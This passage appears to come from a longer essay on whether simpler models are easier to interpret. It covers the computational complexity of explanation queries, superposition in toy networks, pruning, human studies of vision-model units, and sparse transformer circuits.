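Users of an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data, normally look at a graph of each feature's effect. The program has to turn those graphs into long tables of numbers for the language model. In that form, the boosting machine scored 0.49 with GPT-4o and close to zero with GPT-5.4. The low score is weak evidence of how well a doctor would do with the graphs.

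What makes a question hard may also differ between the language model and people. Three of the held-out questions asked for a prediction from data with seven to nine active features, and the language model got 90% of them right across all the models. Three others used simple linear data with two to four features, and it got only 29% right. With only six questions, this difference may be due to how they were written. People showed the opposite pattern with the apartments, where they did worse with eight visible coefficients than with two.

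Most important, the questions test only one of the things readers need to do, which is to work out what the model computes. Small models already help people with that task. Because the features are called x₀ and x₁, no question can test whether a reader notices that a prediction makes no sense. The apartment experiments showed that people can be good at the first task and bad at the second, and this score doesn't show whether language models have the same weakness.

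The doubts matter less if the overseer is a language model, because the score then comes from the same type of reader. Singh and colleagues tested something close to this by giving ten of their evolved models to AI agents that analyse data. Another language model compared the agents' analyses with those of human experts on a benchmark of 13 research questions. By its assessment, the analyses improved by 8% to 73%, and the weakest agents gained the most.

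One of those questions concerned mortgage lending. With HingeEBM's printed coefficients, the agents detected a small effect of the applicant's gender, which is the kind of effect a fairness audit is meant to find. The average mark of one agent's analyses rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. But the coefficient describes only the visible part of the model. If the hidden part also depends on gender, the printed number could be too small or too large, and an agent that reads only the printout cannot tell.

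## The computing cost of answering questions about a model

An overseer can learn about a model by running it, without reading it. Suppose the agents that analysed the mortgage data wanted to know whether HingeEBM ever changes its prediction because of an applicant's gender. Instead of trusting the printed coefficient, they could run the model on pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. How much they can learn this way depends on how much computing the question takes. That amount is a second kind of complexity, distinct from measures of the model itself such as node counts and weight sums.

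A classifier with 20 yes/no features has about a million possible inputs, and a laptop can try them all in seconds. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. So for large models, it matters whether a question can be answered without trying every input.

### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every input does not take polynomial time, because each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of inputs.

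The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most experts believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

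A counting problem is the task of finding how many solutions there are. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) gives the example of counting the inputs that differ from a given input in at most five features and get a different output. The hardest counting problems of this kind are *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P"), and experts believe they are harder still.

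These labels describe the worst case, so an NP-hard question may still be quick to answer for most models in a family.

### Three questions about one decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use these labels to compare families of models. They imagine a journal that rejects a paper automatically, and an editor who has to explain the rejection. The editor could answer any of three questions:

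- *Minimum change:* what is the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip the decision? The editor might reply that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough.
- *Minimum sufficient reason:* what is the smallest set of features that settles the decision, whatever the values of the others? Perhaps the journal rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
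- *Counting completions:* if we know only some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? Perhaps the journal accepts only 1 in 20 of the papers that don't cite it.

A linear model with three yes/no features is small enough to answer all three by hand:

> If 5a + 3b + c ≥ 5, yes.
> Otherwise, no.

For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum is 9, so the output is yes. Fixing a at 1 guarantees a yes, because the sum is at least 5 even if b and c are both 0. Fixing b and c at 1 isn't enough, because the sum drops to 4 when a is 0. The minimum sufficient reason is therefore a alone. The minimum change is also a alone, since flipping it changes the output to no, while flipping both b and c doesn't. If we know only that b is 1, two of the four completions give a yes.

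The output is yes exactly when a is 1, so b and c never affect it. But a reader who saw a weight of 3 on b would reasonably assume that b mattered.

### Why the ranking depends on the question

For linear models, the first two questions have a shortcut, which is to rank the features by how strongly their current values push towards the current output. The order here is a, b, c. If changing any two features can flip the decision, changing the top two will. The top two are also the pair most able to settle the decision, so it is enough to fix them, set the rest to their least favourable values and check whether the output stays the same.

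Counting completions has no such shortcut, because it requires knowing how many combinations of weights reach the threshold.

Barceló and colleagues compare linear models with *free binary decision diagrams*, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and in which no path tests the same feature twice. Counting completions is easy for these diagrams because an algorithm can start at the leaves and add up the completions at each node until it reaches the top. A similar algorithm can find the minimum change. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard, even for ordinary decision trees.

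A decision tree for loans might first test whether the applicant has a steady job. If so, it tests for savings and approves the loan if there are any. In all other cases, it approves the loan only if there is a guarantor. An applicant with a job, no savings and a guarantor goes through all three tests, but the guarantor alone is enough for approval. The branch that a case follows always contains a sufficient reason for the decision, but the smallest sufficient reason may be shorter or may involve features from other branches. A computer can quickly check any one set of features, but there are 142,506 ways to choose five features out of 30.

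| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Experts believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. For a network, even checking whether a proposed set of features determines the decision is hard, and finding the smallest such set also requires a search.

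Barceló and colleagues call one family more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if the question falls into an easier class for the first family. This allows comparisons between families that counts of nodes and weights can't provide. Networks come last or joint last on every question, as most people would expect, but diagrams and linear models each beat the other on one question.

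Counting is less of a problem for linear models than the table suggests. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can tally how many combinations produce each total. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, it only has to track ten totals, from 0 to 9. Barceló and colleagues also show that an algorithm can efficiently approximate the count for any linear model. Neither method works for networks in general.

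The diagrams' advantage is also limited, because polynomial time is measured relative to the size of the model. An algorithm that visits every leaf of a tree once is fast by this definition, but the tree for a function like parity is enormous. Questions about trees are easy to answer partly because so much of the computation is done in building the tree.

The ranking can also change when the question concerns every input instead of one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) calls these global and local questions. It proves that for linear models, finding features that settle every decision is harder than finding features that settle a single one. In the example above, c could matter only if 5a + 3b came to exactly 4, and ruling that out means checking the combinations of a and b. For trees and neural networks, finding features that settle a single decision is harder.

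An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses gender is asking a global question. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that such questions can be hard to answer even for additive models, the type that exposed the asthma pattern. When each feature has only a few values, a computer can find the minimum change and the minimum sufficient reason in polynomial time. But checking whether the model ignores a given feature is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. A graph may show that a feature has a small effect, but someone still has to work out whether that effect ever changes a decision.

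### What a second linear model does

An ensemble combines several models, often by majority vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that combining just two linear models can turn easy questions into hard ones. Their construction works with the weights from the earlier example:

> Model 1: yes if 5a + 3b + c ≤ 7.5
> Model 2: yes if 5a + 3b + c ≥ 8.5

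A tie counts as yes, so the pair outputs no only when both models output no. That requires a sum of exactly 8, which happens when a and b are 1 and c is 0. If we lower both thresholds by 1, the pair outputs no only for a sum of exactly 7. No combination of 5, 3 and 1 adds up to 7, so the new pair outputs yes for every input.

*Subset sum* is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. A fast way to determine whether a pair of linear models ever outputs no would also give a fast way to solve subset sum. A similar argument shows that the minimum change is hard to find. The minimum sufficient reason is also hard to find, because a yes decision can be settled without any features exactly when the pair always outputs yes. With five linear models, finding the minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for neural networks.

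This is a problem for premise 2, because a small increase in size makes questions about the model much harder to answer. A pair of linear models with 30 features each has 60 weights in total, the same number as one linear model with 60 features. The minimum change and minimum sufficient reason are easy to find for the single model but not for the pair, so counting weights misses this difference.

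In practice the loss may be much smaller, since subset sum is hard only when the numbers are large or very precise. Suppose a bank uses two scorecards, both of which assign a whole number of points from 0 to 100 to each of 30 yes/no features. Each scorecard has at most 3,001 possible totals, so there are at most about nine million pairs, and a computer can easily list the ones that occur. Rounding a linear model's weights may therefore help an overseer's software more than removing a few of them.

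Ensembles of trees behave differently. Bassan and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of trees, most of the questions can still be answered in polynomial time. The exception is finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. Their algorithms take roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m leaves each. Two trees with 200 leaves each take about 40,000 steps, while a hundred trees with four leaves each take about 10⁶⁰, although both ensembles have 400 leaves. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

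For neural networks, the evidence on size is mixed. Barceló and colleagues prove, under a standard kind of assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, that the minimum change is easier to find with 6 layers than with 36. But Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding the minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard even for the family of networks with a single hidden layer, which are as shallow as the two-neuron tumour example.

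### Whether hard to compute means hard to understand

None of these theorems is about how well people understand a model. One conference reviewer of the paper by Barceló and colleagues objected that it links interpretability by definition to the computation needed to answer questions about a model, without examining whether the link is adequate (NeurIPS, 2020). The published paper says that its notion of interpretability is not meant to be definitive, and that the results show how far a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom. That description is fair, but agreement with folk wisdom gives premise 2 little support, because the folk wisdom about trees and linear models is what needs testing.

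A model can be easy to read even when some questions about its decisions are computationally hard to answer. For example, a bank might approve a loan if the applicant meets all the conditions of at least one of 50 short rules, none of which contains the word "not". The minimum sufficient reason for a decision is the smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees it. For an approved applicant, this is the shortest rule they satisfy. For a rejected applicant, it is the smallest set of missing conditions that blocks all 50 rules, and finding that is NP-hard in general. If interpretability were judged by how hard these reasons are to compute, the same rules would be interpretable for approved applicants but not for rejected ones.

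The reviewer also asked why a sufficient reason has to be the smallest possible. Barceló and colleagues argue that a reason with fewer features is more informative. But an overseer would often accept a reason with no superfluous features, even if a shorter one exists. For a tree, a computer can find such a reason by going through the features one at a time and dropping each one if the rest still settle the decision. For the loan applicant above, this leaves only the guarantor. The one hard entry for trees in the table therefore probably matters little.

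There is better evidence that theoretical hardness overstates the practical difficulty for some families of models. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that finding a sufficient reason is hard in theory but efficient in practice for several families, and that exact methods didn't scale to neural networks. Barceló and colleagues accept that their focus on the worst case is a limitation, and suggest looking for the properties of a model that determine how hard it is to answer questions about it in practice.

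Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis more firmly. They argue that because so little is known about these problems, it makes sense to ask first which ones can be solved without extra assumptions. They concede that trained networks might have some helpful internal structure, but they think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. Those experiments are mostly about finding the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, so they support worst-case analysis for networks much more than for trees or scorecards.

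Another objection is that complexity classes describe how computing time grows as models get larger, not how long it takes to answer a question about a particular small model. Jin and Sendhoff's tumour data have nine features. If each takes ten values, there are a billion possible inputs, and a computer could run any of their 41 networks on all of them, so the NP-hardness of questions about networks is irrelevant. The number of input features matters much more. If the features were all yes/no, a model that used 5 of them would have 32 possible combinations of values to check, and one that used 72 would have about 5 × 10²¹. This is a good reason for an overseer with a computer to prefer models that use few features, whatever family they come from.

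People don't run these algorithms, but how hard they find a question is somewhat related to how much computing it takes. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) gave people small versions of NP-complete problems and compared the results with an earlier experiment on the knapsack problem. In the earlier experiment, people had 25 seconds to decide whether any selection from six items was valuable enough without being too heavy. This is equivalent to asking whether any input makes two linear models with six features both output yes. People answered correctly 83% of the time.

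On the other two problems, accuracy was 85% (routes between 20 cities) and 87% (logical conditions on five variables), so people could usually answer these small cases correctly even though the problems are NP-complete. The hardness of the individual case predicted accuracy. In all three problems, people made more mistakes where the constraints were neither loose nor tight, which is also where algorithms need the most time on average. In the logical problem, extra conditions slowed people down without significantly affecting their accuracy, much as longer rule sets did in the experiments by Lage and colleagues.

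The study therefore gives some support for a link between the computation a problem requires and how hard people find it, but only for single cases, not for families of models. It included no problems with known polynomial-time algorithms for comparison, and its puzzles weren't about classifiers.

The link between computational difficulty and human understanding is also more convincing for hard computations than for easy ones. If no computer can find the minimum sufficient reason for a large model's decision, an unaided person is unlikely to find it reliably. But an answer that is easy to compute can still be too long to take in, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* warns that sufficient reasons may be too large for human decision makers to handle. People can also fail at a short computation, as they did with the sum with eight coefficients in the apartment experiments.

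## Size and capability in neural networks

Pruning a decision tree leaves fewer tests to read without changing what the remaining ones mean. A neural network learns features, which are patterns it represents internally, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. A network with fewer neurons, however, may pack several features into each one, so a reader has fewer neurons to examine but each is harder to understand.

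### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers call this overlapping storage *superposition*. The idea was already around when Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave what they believed was the first clear demonstration of it. One of their networks receives the strengths of five features, compresses them into two numbers and tries to recover the original five:

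> h = W·x
> recovered x = max(0, Wᵀ·h + b)

Here x holds the five strengths, and h holds the two compressed numbers, which stand in for two neurons. W gives each feature a direction in the plane, Wᵀ applies the same weights in reverse, and b holds five constants.

What the network learns depends on how often the five features occur. If all five are usually present, the network represents the two most important ones on separate axes and drops the rest. If each is absent 90% of the time, the network represents all five, in directions 72 degrees apart that form a pentagon.

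The reading for a feature is the extent to which the two numbers point in its direction. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so an active feature adds 0.31 of its strength to the readings of its two neighbours. These are the readings before the constants and the maximum, for features of strength 1:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
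| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the case in the second row and calls the excess of 0.31 modest. When only one feature is active, the errors are easy to remove. The maximum removes the negative readings, and adding a constant of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

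The third row is worse because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same two numbers as feature 2 at strength 0.62, so nobody could tell the two cases apart by looking inside the network. But if each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 8% of cases. The network gains three extra features but occasionally makes a mistake.

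With five dimensions, each feature gets its own axis at right angles to the others, so the features don't interfere and each neuron represents one feature. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's responses to the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a reader who studies that neuron alone finds a mixture of all five features.

Which network is smaller depends on what we count. The pentagon network has two neurons and nine nonzero weights in W, while the five-neuron network has five nonzero weights. The sum of squared weights is 5 for both. Minimising the number of neurons would therefore favour the jumbled pentagon over the readable five-neuron network, while minimising nonzero weights would do the opposite. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may similarly be noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones.

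### Whether more neurons help

Widening a network doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between its features. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 30 dimensions on data with 400 features, doubling the dimensions just doubled the number of features it learned. Adding neurons ends the overlap only once there are about as many neurons as useful features, and a large language model probably has far fewer neurons than useful features to learn.

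Wider networks have less interference between features. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the typical overlap between two directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so it would be about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Less interference helps the network's accuracy, but a reader who inspects one neuron still sees a mixture of features.

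Networks of the same size can also differ greatly in how many of their neurons have a single meaning. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features into 64 numbers and trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover the features. They counted a neuron as having a single meaning if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its response. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, produced networks with the same error but very different numbers of single-meaning neurons. In the best case, 508 of the 512 features had at least one single-meaning neuron.

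Jermyn and colleagues worked out how their cleanest networks recovered the features, but not how the most mixed ones did. These networks don't differ in error or neuron count, so they would share a single point on a Pareto front, and an optimiser using only those two measures would not favour the one that people can understand. Adding neurons made the networks cleaner but required more computation, and a simple attempt to reduce the computation by making the networks sparse raised the error substantially.

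All of this comes from artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that a neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove superposition. Two features in a two-neuron network can be at right angles, with no interference, and still give both neurons two meanings if their directions are at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found studies that disagree about whether single-meaning neurons are associated with better or worse performance.

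### Removing weights from a trained network

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) ran an early test on the image classifier ResNet-50. They thought pruning might improve interpretability by removing clutter, harm it by forcing the network to compress its concepts, or make no difference.

The researchers removed 20% of the weights, retrained the network from an early stage, removed 20% of the remaining weights, and so on. After each round, they used an automated method called network dissection to test the network's units, which are sets of neurons that apply the same weights across the image. The method compared the parts of an image where a unit was most active with the parts that people had labelled as, say, sky or wood. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the combined area, which is a lenient threshold.

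Accuracy and the number of interpretable units, out of 2,048 in the last group of layers, both held up until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then declined together. Even with 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable at the start were still interpretable, and about 70% of those represented the same concept as before.

So a network with a sixth of the weights was no easier to interpret by this test, which counts against premise 2 if complexity means the number of weights. The experiment is weaker evidence about superposition, because pruning removed no units, so the features had as many dimensions as before. Frankle and Bau suggest that removing whole units might give completely different results. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) later found a small benefit from pruning. When researchers reset the surviving weights to their random starting values, some neurons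 responded to simple concepts such as colours before any retraining.

### Matching images to units

Network dissection measures interpretability without human participants. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) recruited more than 1,900 people to judge 767 units from nine image models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million.

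Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images they thought would activate it more. When the examples were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for random guessing. Neither a larger model nor a larger training set (400 million images instead of 1 million) made a practical difference, and participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

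Those scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the new images were the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used images from the 99th percentile, which still activated the unit strongly, accuracy dropped sharply. People could recognise the extreme cases without understanding much about how the unit responded to other images.

A follow-up study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced the participants with a program that matches images by visual similarity. The program's average scores for the nine models correlated at 0.98 with the human scores, so the study could extend the comparison to 835 models and more than 70 million units. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5, and GoogLeNet ranked first for interpretability. Within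 a model, however, wider layers tended to have more interpretable units, as the pentagon example would suggest, though the cause may be something related to width, such as the layer's depth in the network.

### Correcting for guesses

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed with a control experiment that participants in the matching task can pick the right image by elimination, without knowing what a unit detects. If the images that barely activate the unit all show corn, and one of the two new images also shows corn, the answer must be the other one.

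Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. Anyone relying on those examples should have scored 50%.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
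| Difference reported by Colin and colleagues | 23 points | 27 points |

Subtracting the baselines puts ViT-B/32 above ResNet-50, reversing their original order. This reversal depends on the method of correction, and subtraction isn't the only reasonable one. The maximum possible gain over baseline was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46.4 for ViT-B/32, and both models achieved about 57% of their possible gain. The control experiment therefore doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable. It does show that a three-point gap on this task is too small to rank two models, since elimination alone helped more than twice as much with one as with the other.

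### Where a feature is and what it means

For their main study, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images. They also stopped testing individual neurons, because superposition makes those hard to interpret. Instead they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction is meant to correspond to one learned feature.

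The study compared six vision transformers, a common type of image network. ViT-S and ViT-B, which is twice as wide, were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses, and were the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three features that mattered most to a model's prediction. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active in them, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible. They then did one of two tasks:

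- *Where:* click on the part of a new photograph where the feature should be active. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 means the most active spot.
- *What:* describe the feature in a short phrase and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5.

A separate model scored each description's plausibility, meaning how well it matched image patches where the feature was most active. The chance level was 0.19. A language model scored agreement, meaning how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

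| Model | Where | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The only comparison of size is between ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. People located ViT-B's features better and agreed more about what they were, while plausibility was nearly equal. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B still scored higher, 73.8 to 69.2. This is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts, but it is only one pair of models. Less superposition could explain the result, since ViT-B has twice as many dimensions, but the autoencoder was supposed to remove most of that problem.

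Size alone can't explain how well people understand a model's features. The foundation models are the same size as ViT-B, yet people located their features less well, with scores from 71 to 79.7, and described them less plausibly. The difference must come from the training method or data.

It is less clear whether capability matters. Performance on image classification, on dividing an image into labelled regions, and on grouping the parts of an object did not significantly predict any of the interpretability scores. But six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability and capability are largely independent, because only a very high correlation could reach significance in such a small sample. The correlations for the first two tasks were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, in line with the −0.5 across 835 models.

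One of the two properties that predicted the scores was how focal a feature was, meaning how much of its activity fell on a small part of the image. More focal features scored higher on all three measures, with correlations from 0.82 for agreement to 0.99 for plausibility. It is easier for people to tell what a feature responds to when it is active on a turtle's shell than when it is active across half the scene.

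The other was broad semantic agreement with people, for example that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one data set, but 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant on another. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as which butterflies look alike, made no significant difference.

DINOv3's training explicitly promotes local features, and people located its features almost nine points better than those of DINOv2. With so few models, the difference could have other causes, but it suggests that developers can improve interpretability without shrinking the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) supports this for text. It describes language models with a built-in module for human-understandable concepts. All four of their interpretability metrics improved as training compute grew a thousandfold.

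Readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for location and agreement. An overseer who asks reviewers whether they understand a model could easily approve the wrong one.

The autoencoders are the weakest part of the study. They captured 71% to 90% of the variation in the models' internal values, so participants never saw features from the rest. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on CLIP, only half of the original features reappeared. Counting only the features that reappeared changed each model's location score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored highest, so the ranking seems fairly reliable. Another limitation is that participants never had to find a fault.

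### A fall and then a rise

Chris Olah, a coauthor of the superposition paper, has a conjecture that includes both directions of the size effect. Evan Hubinger (2019), posting as evhub, reported it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* and cautioned that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

On this account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer until the models reach around human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay clear but become alien, so the models are harder to interpret again. If this is right, a network chosen as a compromise from the middle of a range could be the hardest to interpret.

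Olah later played down the idea in the discussion under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, describing the original graph as a sketch of a vague intuition, drawn for a talk in about 2017. The intuition came from unsystematic observations. A network for recognising handwritten digits was easy to understand without a hidden layer but very hard to understand with one. Larger image networks seemed clearer, and InceptionV1 seemed clearer than the older AlexNet.

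Olah also suggested that the weaker networks might have overfitted their data or had more superposition, or that the pattern might be specific to images. In an exchange that the post quotes, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had already objected that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

The human studies hardly test the first fall in readability or the rise that follows. GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, ranked first among 835 models, which fits Olah's impression that it is unusually readable. But it was also the smallest of the nine models that people judged in 2023. The larger survey covered only models with accuracies of roughly 60% to 90% on a standard set of photographs, and neither comparison included linear models or networks with a single hidden layer.

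Results from more capable models are easy to fit to the curve, partly because there is no independent way to place each model on it, so almost any pair of results would fit. The step from ViT-S to ViT-B could be part of the rise, and the step from ViT-B to the foundation models part of the final fall. Colin and colleagues do suggest that foundation models may have developed superhuman features. A real test would train one type of network on the same data at many sizes, starting from a linear model, and give the same kind of readers the same tasks.

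In the automated study by Zimmermann and colleagues, however, the interpretability of a ResNet-50 rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. This doesn't refute Olah, since a partly trained large network isn't the same as a small one.

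### More clear neurons, but a smaller share

Whether interpretability rises with size may also depend on whether we measure the number of clear neurons or their share of all neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined language models with up to 30 billion weights and vision models with up to 5 billion. They looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models, on the theory that a neuron with one clear meaning is more likely to recur than one with a random mixture of meanings.

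The number of recurring neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was.

For a series of vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the images that most activated each neuron had a single visual feature in common. As the models grew, the two groups also diverged, with the proportion of neurons that passed rising among the recurring ones and falling among the others. No people judged the images, and Dravid and colleagues caution that such measures show only relative trends.

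Some of the recurring neurons are very precise. In a language model with 6.9 billion weights, one neuron picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with a score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A larger network could therefore help an overseer who is looking for one concept, if that concept has a clear neuron. But an overseer who has to rule out a fault anywhere in the network must also examine the mixed neurons, which become more numerous and harder to interpret as the network grows.

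## Sparsity and circuit size in neural networks

Frankle and Bau removed weights from a network that had already learned to use them. There is good evidence that a network limited to few weights during training becomes organised differently. The evidence concerns *circuits*, where a circuit is the part of a network that suffices for one behaviour, described as nodes and the edges between them. If small circuits are easy to understand, sparsity is the best candidate for a simple measure that tracks interpretability in neural networks.

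### Training with most weights at zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. These models are transformers, in which attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones and neurons process the information at each token.

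After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. The number it kept fell gradually over the first half of training, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code, so it acts as a two-class classifier on each task. In one task, it chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a string (a piece of quoted text). In another, it determines whether a variable holds a string or a set.

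A pruning algorithm then searched for the circuit behind each task by looking for the smallest set of active nodes that reached a loss of 0.15. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes a number, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The algorithm switched a node off by freezing it at its average value over the training text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

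Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the network running made performance on that task collapse.

### Two circuits that people have read

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. One neuron in the first layer becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
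2. Another neuron in that layer becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. Where the string has to end, a later attention head looks back for the token that activated the first neuron.
4. The head copies the second neuron's value from that token. A positive value makes the model output a double mark, and a negative value makes it output a single one.

Anyone who has read these steps can predict the output, so the circuit is simulatable in Lipton's sense. A person can also name what each part means.

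A circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. If the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

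Gao and colleagues read the circuit, predicted a previously unnoticed error on long lists, and confirmed it in the complete network. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. This is some of the better evidence that a small mechanism helps people find faults. However, the researchers interpreted the circuits themselves, and each one took them about a day.

### A larger network with smaller circuits

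The number of nonzero weights and the total number of weights are both natural measures of a network's complexity, and Gao and colleagues varied them separately.

When the total number of weights was fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse, which is the trade-off one would expect from premise 2. But when the number of nonzero weights was fixed, a larger network had smaller circuits and made better predictions. An optimiser that measured complexity by counting nonzero weights would treat the larger and smaller networks as equally complex, while one that counted neurons would penalise the larger network for the extra size that made it easier to understand.

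The reason is probably the same as in the pentagon example. In a wider network, the same number of connections is spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections and less need to serve several functions.

The larger network also has more freedom in where it puts its connections. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of bits needed to say which weights are nonzero grows in proportion to

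> L₀ · log N

where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total. Naming one position among a million takes about 20 bits, and naming one among a billion takes about 30. If 1,000 weights are nonzero, locating them takes roughly 20,000 bits in the smaller network and 30,000 in the larger. By description length, then, the network with the smaller circuits is the more complex of the two.

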